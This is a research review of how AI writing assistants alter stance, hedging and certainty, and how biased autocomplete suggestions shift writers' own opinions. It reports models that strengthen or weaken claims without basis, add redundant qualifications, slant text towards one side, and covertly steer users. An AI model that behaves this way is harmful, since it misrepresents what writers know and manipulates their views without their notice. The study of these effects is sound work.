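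Abdulhai and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on average) and commented less on clarity. Those reviews were almost entirely AI-generated, so they show more about the criteria models apply when judging a paper than about what happens to a reviewer's opinion when a model edits it.

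### How readers saw the writers

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, April 2026, since revised) points the other way. In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote opinions, with and without AI, on three political propositions from a pool of 100 that the researchers balanced between left and right. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI version of each paragraph.

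A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI might be involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes. About ten readers rated each paragraph. In the main analysis, the researchers left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, reasoning that these writers would be unlikely to use the AI's.

The April version gives these average differences between the AI-assisted and unaided paragraphs, on scales from 0 to 100:

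| What readers judged | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Extremity of political opinion | +4.3 |
| Openness to changing their views | −0.7 |
| Confidence | +7.4 |
| Clarity | +9.0 |
| Informativeness | +22.7 |
| Relevance | +8.3 |
| Optimism | +9.5 |
| Hope | +8.9 |
| Friendliness | +4.5 |
| Anger | −3.2 |
| Disgust | −3.1 |

The revised version reports a change of 4.5 points in extremity and 7.8 in confidence. The shift in extremity is modest, but all 29 attributes changed by more than chance would explain, and the three models nearly always shifted them in the same direction. Writers came across as more extreme but less angry, so an edit that calms a text's tone doesn't necessarily moderate its position.

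Readers' impressions of the writers' social background changed much more. The odds that a reader would place a writer above a given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI, which would raise a 50% chance to about 84%. The odds were 4.4 times as high for income, 4.1 times for seeming to be a native English speaker, and 1.1 times for seeming to be White. A parent writing to a council might welcome some of these changes, but they would also give councillors a less accurate picture of who uses the library.

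Readers' impressions shifted less when the model revised a full paragraph, and extremity rose most when it had only bullet points. This is probably because a list of reasons leaves out the concessions a person makes when writing in full, so the model builds a case from the arguments on one side.

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They seldom edited it, and their edits were mostly light. However, AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged against the writers' own answers to the same questions. This suggests that the AI was not simply helping people who struggle to put a strong opinion into words, and who may therefore seem milder than they are.

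The writers' stated attitudes are also evidence against that explanation, at least for extremity. The researchers asked them to rate their agreement that they were okay with various effects of AI, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The average was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative, but only 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. On the whole, writers were most accepting of the largest effects. Yet many of them chose paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, a warning about such effects made no reliable difference to writers' choices.

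One explanation is that paragraphs whose writers seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Readers may place a muddled paragraph near the middle of the scale because they can't tell what its writer wants. If a model states the same position plainly, it could seem more extreme. Some of the rise in perceived extremity may therefore come from clearer writing rather than a change in position, and readers' ratings alone can't separate the two.

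### Trust and persuasion

Impressions matter more if they change what readers do. Röttger and colleagues ran two further studies to test whether they do, using 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Each pair had a person's own paragraph and one that AI had written from that person's bullet points. The researchers chose the 200 pairs with the largest average differences in readers' ratings and the 200 with the smallest.

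The first of these studies measured trust with money. For each of four paragraphs, 802 readers received 20p and decided how much to pass to the author. The researchers told them that the author would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so passing on more money meant trusting the author more. In fact, the researchers had fixed the returns in advance. Readers passed on an average of 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph. The gap was 2.49p for the high-difference pairs and 0.58p for the low-difference pairs.

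In the other study, which measured persuasion, almost 8,000 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position on a 100-point scale. This advantage was 2.87 points for the high-difference pairs and not detectable for the low-difference pairs.

The researchers suggest that the effects come from AI assistance that distorts, rather than from AI assistance in general. They may be right, but their measure of distortion averages all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness. A pair could count as highly distorted because the writer's paragraph gave few reasons and the model's gave many, and readers might have been responding to the better arguments. The researchers also selected the high- and low-difference pairs from existing paragraphs rather than varying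 the difference experimentally. The studies show that readers trust AI-assisted writers more and find them more persuasive, but not how much of that depends on changes in stance.

### Why one study found neutrality and the other extremity

The most important difference between the two studies is whether the model was given the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues always supplied at least a rating, which indicated which side to argue and roughly how strongly. The heavy users in the money trial could begin with an open question, and a model that hasn't been given the writer's opinion would reasonably cover several. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the self-driving car essays became milder even though they already stated a position. But those are selected examples, and the models often had an expert's comments as well.

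The questions probably mattered too, because it is easier to answer "it depends" to a question about money and happiness than to a proposition that people are expected to agree or disagree with, such as "the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations".

The studies also measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues counted neutral essays, whereas Röttger and colleagues averaged how extreme writers seemed. Both numbers can rise in the same set of texts. For example, a set of 100 drafts might have 10 at the midpoint of 50, 10 mildly in favour at 60, and 80 clearly in favour at 80. Their average distance from the midpoint is 25. If editing moves the mild drafts to 50 and the clear ones to 85, the number of neutral texts doubles from 10 to 20, and the average distance rises to 28.

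Finally, the two studies used different judges and comparisons. In the money study, GPT-4o sorted the essays into three categories, and the researchers compared different people, some of whom had chosen to rely on the model. In the political study, human readers rated two paragraphs by the same writer on the same proposition. The finding on extremity is therefore more secure, although it comes from political opinions in one country and from models that are no longer current.

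One experiment could test most of these explanations at once. Researchers could ask people for their opinions on both kinds of question, randomly decide whether the assistant receives those opinions, and have human raters and a model judge every text on both measures. If the explanation based on the writer's position is right, neutral texts should become more common mainly when the assistant doesn't know the writer's opinion.

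### A pull towards one side

An average change in extremity can also hide a bias on a particular topic. If an assistant makes supporters of a policy sound keener and opponents sound milder, the two changes may cancel out in the average, even though every text has moved in the same direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shift when they asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve social media posts on contested topics while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

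A set of classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. In the main analysis they kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their view. These edits still showed a consistent shift on most topics. Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion and action on climate change, but away from it on atheism.

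The same model also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. This looks more like a preference for positive wording than a political preference, which would fit the rise in optimism that Röttger and colleagues found. But positive wording doesn't explain the whole shift, which correlated moderately (0.41) across models and topics with the opinion a model gave when the researchers asked it for a statement on the topic. Atheism was an exception, because the models' statements about it were favourable but their edits still made posts less supportive of it.

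The scores should be read with some caution. The classifiers correctly identified the side a post took about 87% of the time, and the scores measure their confidence that a post is in favour. A more explicit post could therefore score higher even if its support is no stronger. No human readers checked the shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* describes rewrites designed to flip a classifier's verdict while keeping a post's content the same.

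Their mathematical description of an edit helps to relate the different findings. If *x* is the position of the draft and *y* the position of the edited text, then

*y* = *ν* + *m*(*x* − *ν*)

where *ν* is the position that the assistant leaves unchanged and *m* is the proportion of a draft's distance from *ν* that survives the edit. Their model assumes that *m* lies between 0 and 1, so drafts always move towards *ν*. Allowing *m* to exceed 1 adds the case in which editing makes positions more extreme. These invented values show the three patterns:

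| Pattern | *m* | *ν* | Opponent's draft at 0.20 | Mild supporter's draft at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Towards one side | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Towards both extremes | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

An opponent's draft becomes milder if an assistant moderates opinions in general, but also if it favours the other side, so researchers can't tell which is happening from a single edited text. They need drafts from both sides of the question.

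Small shifts could add up if many people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this on data from real social networks, with each person's opinion a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they saw expressed. In a simplified example, everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to their original view and 0.8 to what they read, and the assistant makes every post 0.02 more favourable than its writer intended. Readers shift slightly, then write posts from their new position, to which the assistant adds another 0.02. The average opinion eventually settles 0.08 higher (0.8 ÷ 0.2 × 0.02), four times the original bias. In the researchers' simulations, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Those figures depend on readers taking the edited posts at face value and being as easily influenced as the model assumes, which nobody has tested on a real platform.

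Each of these measures would give a different result for the polished library letter. A judge choosing between for, against and neutral could reasonably still choose "against" and record no change. Readers rating the parent's opposition would probably find it weaker, and those rating the parent's confidence might find it stronger. A score for support of the closure would rise, but nobody could tell from one letter whether the assistant favours closing libraries or softens every complaint.

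## Hedges, and how strongly a text claims things

Two letters can oppose the same closure in the same voice but differ in how easily they could be proved wrong, and much of that difference comes from hedges and boosters. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests testing whether an edit has strengthened a claim by looking for a situation that the original allows and the revision rules out. If an editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the original but contradicts the revision. Similarly, "often" allows exceptions that "always" rules out. An editor doesn't need to know the true value to use this test, so it doesn't require expertise in the subject.

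### Four reasons to write "may"

*Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's earlier work to explain why writers hedge. They do so because they are unsure, because they want "prudent insurance" in case the claim proves wrong, or because a flat statement might clash with their readers' views. People also hedge purely out of habit.

Someone might write to a house buyer that "the roof may need replacing" for different reasons. A surveyor who couldn't get into the loft doesn't know whether it does. Another surveyor might have seen the rotten beams but work for a firm that is afraid of being sued. A friend who has seen the same beams might not want to spoil the buyer's excitement. And some people put "may" in almost every sentence, even about things they have just seen.

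All four write the same sentence, so an editor who sees only that sentence can't tell which hedge it contains. The rest of the text sometimes helps, for instance if the surveyor mentions that the loft was locked. But one hedge can also serve several purposes. Doctors write "low suspicion" to report that a disease is unlikely. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians said such phrases may also protect them legally.

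Jiang and Hyland distinguish boosters that point to evidence ("demonstrate", "evident") from those that convey the writer's commitment ("really", "surely") and those that mark the end of a scale ("never", "completely"). Cutting "surely" mostly changes the tone, but changing "The council never answers letters" to "The council doesn't answer letters" weakens the claim, because the new sentence leaves room for an occasional reply.

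### What the parent can be held to

The library letter contains three phrases that an editor might cut as padding. One is "as far as I can tell" in "As far as I can tell the sums don't add up", which limits the claim to what the parent checked. If a councillor produced the full accounts and the sums did add up, the parent would still have told the truth about what they could work out, unless they had never looked at any figures. Without the phrase, the same accounts would prove the parent wrong.

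"Probably" shows how sure the parent is. If the saving turns out to be large, the parent guessed wrong, but anyone who says "probably" when they are 70% sure should expect to be wrong about three times in ten. "The saving is small" doesn't allow for that possibility, and the polished letter's "minimal" is even harder to defend.

"I don't think" can be a hedge or a plain statement of opinion. In "I don't think the library opens on Mondays", it hedges a factual claim. But most readers would take "I don't think the council should close the Mill Road library" to mean that the parent thinks the council should keep it open. Word lists don't settle which it is. Jiang and Hyland count "think" and "believe" as boosters, but "feel" and "in my opinion" as hedges.

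An editor who removes "I don't think" would have to write "The council should not close the Mill Road library" to keep the parent's position. The parent would still have to defend almost the same claim, since accounts alone can't disprove an opinion about what a council should do. The edit does remove an "I", and perhaps a hint that the parent is open to persuasion.

### How models change a writer's certainty

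When language models write from scratch, they tend to hedge less than people do. Jiang and Hyland compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, wrote on the same topics. The students used 21.25 hedges per 1,000 words and ChatGPT used 7.46. The students also used more boosters (9.88 against 3.05), so ChatGPT's essays were more impersonal rather than more confident. Jiang and Hyland's earlier comparison, *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), had the same result. Much of the gap in hedges comes from "would", which made up more than a third of the students' total and which ChatGPT hardly used. Without it, the gap shrinks from nearly threefold to just under twofold.

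These comparisons don't show what a model does with hedges a writer has already chosen. Sanosi (2026), in *AI and Metadiscourse*, had ChatGPT-4o revise texts by students of English as a foreign language and found no significant change in how often hedges or boosters appeared. But the total would also stay the same if a model deleted "probably" from one sentence and added "may" to another.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence with its revision. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and also rewrote them as news. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. People agree only weakly on such judgements, but in a test on 240 pairs, the model's judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical person's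 were.

Even when the models were only paraphrasing, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings. For news, the figure reached 75%. By the same measure, 24% of the published news versions of these findings differed in certainty from the originals, though journalists may have had more context and different aims. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. For example, Qwen3 8B paraphrased a radiology report that listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and presented it as the actual explanation.

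GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions. Both made scientific findings more certain about as often as less certain, and Llama lowered the certainty of medical sentences more often than it raised it. Four of the five models made at least half of the most tentative findings more certain, and between 20% and 50% of the most certain findings less certain. This pattern would fit a pull towards a fairly confident middle, much like the pull on stance that Tsirtsis and colleagues described.

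Belem and colleagues also tried instructing models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrased findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the models looked unbiased on average despite these changes. Larger models did not reliably do better. Repeated paraphrasing worsened the problem for medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

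These tasks all required new wording, so the rates for proofreading are probably much lower. They may not be zero, since the grammar edit that reversed a student's premise about self-driving cars also dropped "perhaps".

Clinicians' corrections suggest a similar tendency in AI-drafted medical notes. Zhou and colleagues examined 62,811 sections of notes that AI systems drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians then revised. Clinicians added hedges to reworded passages that had none in 4,803 sections, and removed every hedge from the reworded passages in 3,135. When they replaced one hedge with another, they most often changed "likely" to "possibly". These counts are hard to interpret because the researchers' list of hedges included "or" and "if", and clinicians may have added some hedges for legal protection. About 90% of sections had no hedging change of this kind.

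Summaries also show how models treat the limits of a claim, although a summary, unlike an edit, has to leave things out, and qualifications are easy to drop. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a past-tense result about a study's participants rewritten as a present-tense claim about people in general. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

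Asking for accuracy often backfired. Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the original medical abstracts, but in 46% of DeepSeek's summaries of them with a simple request and 87% when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 31% to 24%. Newer systems that search for sources and write long reports also overstate their findings. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) judged that more than a fifth of each tested system's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited sources supported.

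### Models that add hedges

Some recent models become more cautious than the author when a request makes them look for weaknesses. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra's revisions had 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the original text supported, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications.

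Whether models added unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked the same 12 models only to polish a paragraph, none added any. In further tests with fewer models, unsupported qualifications appeared when the models were asked for scientific accuracy, and were most frequent when they were asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The difference in requests may partly explain the contrast with the findings of Belem and colleagues, who asked models to restate claims but never to check them. The two studies also used different models and measures.

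GPT-6 Astra was right to weaken many of the claims it edited. Two PhD students compared its revisions with the full papers and agreed that 28 of 48 altered claims had needed changing and 10 had not. One of those 10 claims was that one kind of summary simplified research more than another, which the paper's readability scores confirmed. GPT-6 Astra, which had seen only the paragraph, wrote that the evidence didn't establish this.

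The added qualifications were less often justified. The two students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that only 16 were warranted and 36 were redundant, often because the author had already limited the claim. Redundant qualifications help a reader no more than a person's habitual hedges do.

### The argument over cutting hedges

The first reason to cut hedges is clarity. "It may perhaps be possible that the saving could be small" has four hedges where one would do. In a small test by Liao and colleagues, four readers rated GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified revisions as harder to read than its polished ones (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading). They also thought the authors seemed much less certain in the qualified versions (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5).

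Readers can also penalise tentative writers. Studies that Zhou and colleagues review suggest that patients may mistake a doctor's unexplained uncertainty for indecision or poor care. Someone who hedges only out of habit would risk that reaction for no benefit. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 504 papers, adding hedges to confidently worded versions lowered the scores from all three AI reviewers. But adding boosters to tentative versions also lowered the scores.

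Liao and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their two AI reviewers gave scores that were an average of 0.82 points out of 10 lower after another model had removed the unsupported qualifications. This may be because a statement about what the results don't establish looks like careful reasoning, whereas an extra "perhaps" looks like a lack of conviction. Removing the qualifications also shortened the paragraphs, which may explain part of the drop.

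A penalty for hedging probably depends on what readers are used to. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges are nearly universal in papers from most academic fields. Claims are weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in formal subjects such as mathematics, where a proof leaves less to hedge. Caution that seems timid in a mathematics paper could be normal in a sociology paper. Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence that patients may trust a doctor more when the doctor explains uncertainty clearly and with empathy.

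The main argument against removing a true hedge is that it makes the text false. If the parent doesn't know that the saving is small, a letter that flatly says so misrepresents what they know, even if it turns out to be right. If the saving is large, the letter is also wrong about the money, and a councillor could use that mistake to dismiss the rest of it.

Other people may then repeat the stronger claim without seeing the original. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study in which Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined news coverage of health research that had found only correlations. When a university's press release presented the correlations as cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not.

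An editor can make a passage clearer without removing every hedge, by reducing four hedges to one or by replacing a vague hedge with the reason for it, as in "I've only seen the summary budget, but on those figures the sums don't add up." An assistant can't write that sentence without asking, because it doesn't know what the parent has seen.

### Would the author say it without the hedge?

An editor can test a hedge by asking whether the author would assert the sentence without it if someone asked them directly. For example, the council's finance officer might ask the parent, "Are you telling us the saving is small?" If the parent would answer, "Well, I haven't seen the final figures", "probably" should stay. If they would answer, "Yes, it's £9,000 a year, it's in your own report", the editor can cut "probably" or, better, give the figure. Asked whether the council should keep the library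 open, the parent would presumably say yes at once, so "I don't think" doesn't limit the claim, though they may still want to keep it because it sounds like them.

The question has to be whether the writer would send the unhedged sentence in this text, to these readers. The friend who saw the rotten beams would privately agree that the roof needs replacing, but might not want to put it so bluntly to an excited buyer. The cautious surveyor might say it in conversation but never in a signed report. Both would refuse to send the unhedged sentence, so both hedges should stay. Someone who hedges out of habit would see nothing wrong with the sentence without "may".

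An assistant can't decide for the author whether a hedge is needed, because that depends on what the author knows and is willing to claim. When it can't ask, it should leave the hedge in. The author can easily delete a needless "probably" later, but may never notice that a necessary one is gone.

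## How an assistant's suggestions change the writer's own opinions

Suppose the parent signs the polished library letter, although it is milder than their opinion. A week later a neighbour brings up the library, and the parent says the council should take another look at its plan. If signing the letter led to that reply, the parent's opinion has changed to match the text.

To detect this second effect, researchers have to ask writers for their opinions separately from the text. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, essays turned neutral under heavy AI use, but the essays alone can't show whether their writers became neutral too. A writer who checks the final text by asking "Is this what I think?" may notice that it misstates their view, but if their view has changed to match the text, they will honestly answer yes.

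### An assistant that took sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this effect. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words one at a time with the tab key. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when it helped about half of these writers, and that it is bad when it helped the others. One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers always inserted a reminder before the writer's latest sentence.

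Other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the posts by Cohen's *d* of about 0.5. Haste explains part of the shift, since the shift was largest among people who finished quickly, but it was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes. Most people still did much of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

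In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Both effects are small by convention and less than half the size of the effects on the posts, which suggests that people wrote some arguments without adopting them.

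Few writers noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who didn't, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

The experiment had two important gaps. The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, in case people then felt bound by their answers. They asked afterwards what people had thought before the task, but the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound, but it doesn't show how far any individual moved. The unaided group also saw none of the model's arguments, so the assistant's users may have changed their minds simply from reading those arguments.

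### Reading arguments and writing with them

A later study addressed both gaps. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total and published the results in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026).

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote short essays about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions.

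In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison doesn't prove that the act of writing made the difference. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions, which appeared beside the cursor just when they were wondering what to say, than to a list they could skim.

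About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. In the same article, Williams-Ceci is less definite, describing a shift "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the whole group's average moved. People also chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest to begin with.

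In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. Its users' opinions moved towards its position, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not.

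In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of the people who received such suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

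The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. This is surprising, partly because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who talk to ChatGPT are harder to persuade when they think it is biased. The difference might arise because people in a conversation can see which arguments come from the model and discount them, whereas an accepted suggestion becomes part of the writer's own essay, with nothing to mark where it came from. Neither study tested this explanation.

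### When the suggestion arrives before the idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during the writing itself. They had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that took one side, then replayed each session to the writer and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures help to explain that experiment but don't independently confirm it.

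When people write alone, they often pause to search their memory for something to say. This kind of assistant offers a suggestion when they pause, usually within a couple of seconds, so they stop searching and start reading. One participant described the change: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether to accept the suggestion by asking whether they agree with it, which takes less effort than asking what they think about the topic. Participants often accepted a sentence because it was well written or because it didn't contradict anything they planned to say. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong".

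Finally, the writer makes the suggestion their own by rewording it or adding an example from their life, but usually keeps its underlying point. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes then argued against it, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about.

The same thing could happen with the library letter. The parent types "I don't think the council should" and stops to think, and the assistant offers "rush this decision". The parent agrees, presses tab, and adds that the consultation lasted only three weeks. The parent believes every word, but the letter is now about timing, and they may never mention the children who learnt to read at the library. Rejecting suggestions they disagree with does little to prevent this, because if the assistant only offers points about procedure, the ones the parent accepts will all be about procedure too.

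The session records fit this account. "Addiction and distraction" was the topic of 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' finished text, and the users had written about half of that text themselves. Both groups of assisted writers also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. Part of that narrowing is to be expected when an assistant argues for only one side. The evidence for the narrowing is mainly a map of the sentences' embeddings.

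Bhat and colleagues also found that the odds of a topic appearing in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. For text the writer had composed without accepting suggestions, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would tend to receive suggestions about loneliness. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause and effect.

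Evaluating suggestions also took time. On average, assisted writers took 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They generally felt in control because they could reject or change anything, although they couldn't control which ideas the assistant showed them.

### Why opinions might follow the text

This account explains how an assistant's arguments get into an essay, but not why the writer would still hold them when answering a survey. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons, all from older research on how behaviour affects attitudes:

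- **Cognitive dissonance.** People feel uncomfortable when they have written something at odds with their opinion, and adjust the opinion to fit.
- **Self-perception.** People work out what they think partly from what they have done. The parent might reread the letter and conclude that they only ever wanted a delay.
- **Biased scanning.** People who have just worked on one side's arguments remember those arguments more easily when someone asks for their view.

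Jakesch and colleagues consider two further explanations that don't depend on what people write. The first is that the suggestions gave participants new information. But the researchers would have expected new arguments to win people over gradually, and the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. The second is that participants may have deferred to an assistant that seemed to know more than they did. Most credited it with expertise, even when it contradicted them.

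If people who accepted no suggestions did change their minds, biased scanning seems the most natural of the three explanations, because it requires only that they thought about the arguments. Dissonance and self-perception would still be possible if these people had written about the suggested points in their own words. The explanations also lead to different predictions. For instance, dissonance should have the greatest effect on people who wrote against their own views, while biased scanning should have less effect on people who list their own reasons before they see any suggestions. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. The experiments didn't test whether doing this makes suggestions less likely to change a writer's opinions.

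### How long the change lasts, and who has confirmed it

Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they had caused was probably temporary, but they didn't follow up to check.

The closest long-term evidence comes from conversations in which a model tries to persuade someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the average effect on people's self-rated attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Changes of opinion during co-writing might fade in the same way, or they might last longer if people remember the arguments as their own.

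Someone who uses an assistant every day could also renew the effect before it fully fades. If each session moved a person's opinion by 0.1 points and half of the accumulated shift wore off before the next, the total would level off at 0.2 points, twice the effect of a single session. Nobody has measured the shift per session or how fast it fades for a writing assistant.

The two main experiments support each other, since the second used newer models and different topics, and one part of it measured opinions in advance. But four of the six researchers on the second experiment had also worked on the first, and no independent team appears to have directly repeated either one.

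Related research is mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which examines whether gender bias passes from assistants to students, cites a 2023 study of German-language peer reviews that found no such bias in the students' writing. That study also found no significant bias in the assistant's suggestions, so it doesn't count as a failed replication. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reviews evidence that longer suggestions influence opinions more than short ones, and that implicit biases are harder to change than weakly held beliefs. A result about standardised testing may therefore be weak evidence about prejudices people have held for decades.

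### Ordinary assistants and finished drafts

These studies did not measure the effect of an ordinary assistant that corrects a finished draft. The researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong bias. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of a sample of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. The assistants also mostly completed sentences while people were still deciding what to say. A parent who has finished a letter has already decided what to say, and an assistant that changes "their" to "they're" gives them no new argument to consider.

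The possibility that a heavy rewrite changes the writer's opinions is harder to dismiss. The parent who reads, approves and signs the polished letter might still come to believe it, for example through self-perception, where people infer their views from their own actions. But people may also defend a position more firmly once they have written it down themselves. The experiments had no group that asked an assistant to edit a finished draft, so they can't show which tendency is stronger.

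Whether the results matter for ordinary assistants also depends on whether those assistants favour one side without being told to. *IssueBench* (2025) tested eight models from 2024 with realistic writing requests on 212 issues, such as "capitalism", without naming a side to argue for. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took a single position in at least half of its responses. That position was often neutral or one few would dispute, such as opposition to domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

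Newer models differ more from one another. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models writing tasks about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of them, while xAI's Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50. No model was clearly closer to one party than to the others.

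Some of that support may only reflect the wording of the requests. One "neutral" prompt asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already implies a side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that tests based on writing tasks mostly measure whether a model follows instructions. The Swedish results partly fit this argument. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok opposed the first and strongly supported the second, which following the prompt can't explain.

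Editing can introduce a slant too, but Tsirtsis and colleagues measured it only in the edited posts, not in the opinions of the people who might publish them. They also examined X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context for readers, and found that its explanations agreed with anti-abortion posts more often than with pro-choice ones. They traced this slant to one guideline that X had given the model. A company could therefore bias a writing assistant with a single instruction, much as the researchers did in their experiments, and might not realise it.

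## Ownership, from the feeling that a text is one's own to legal authorship

The parent will probably still call the edited letter "my letter", whatever the edit does to their opinions. That phrase can mean four things. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is mine. An authorship claim is the public statement that I wrote it, usually made by putting my name on it. Responsibility means having to answer for its content. Copyright is the legal right to control copying, and it normally belongs first to the author or the author's employer.

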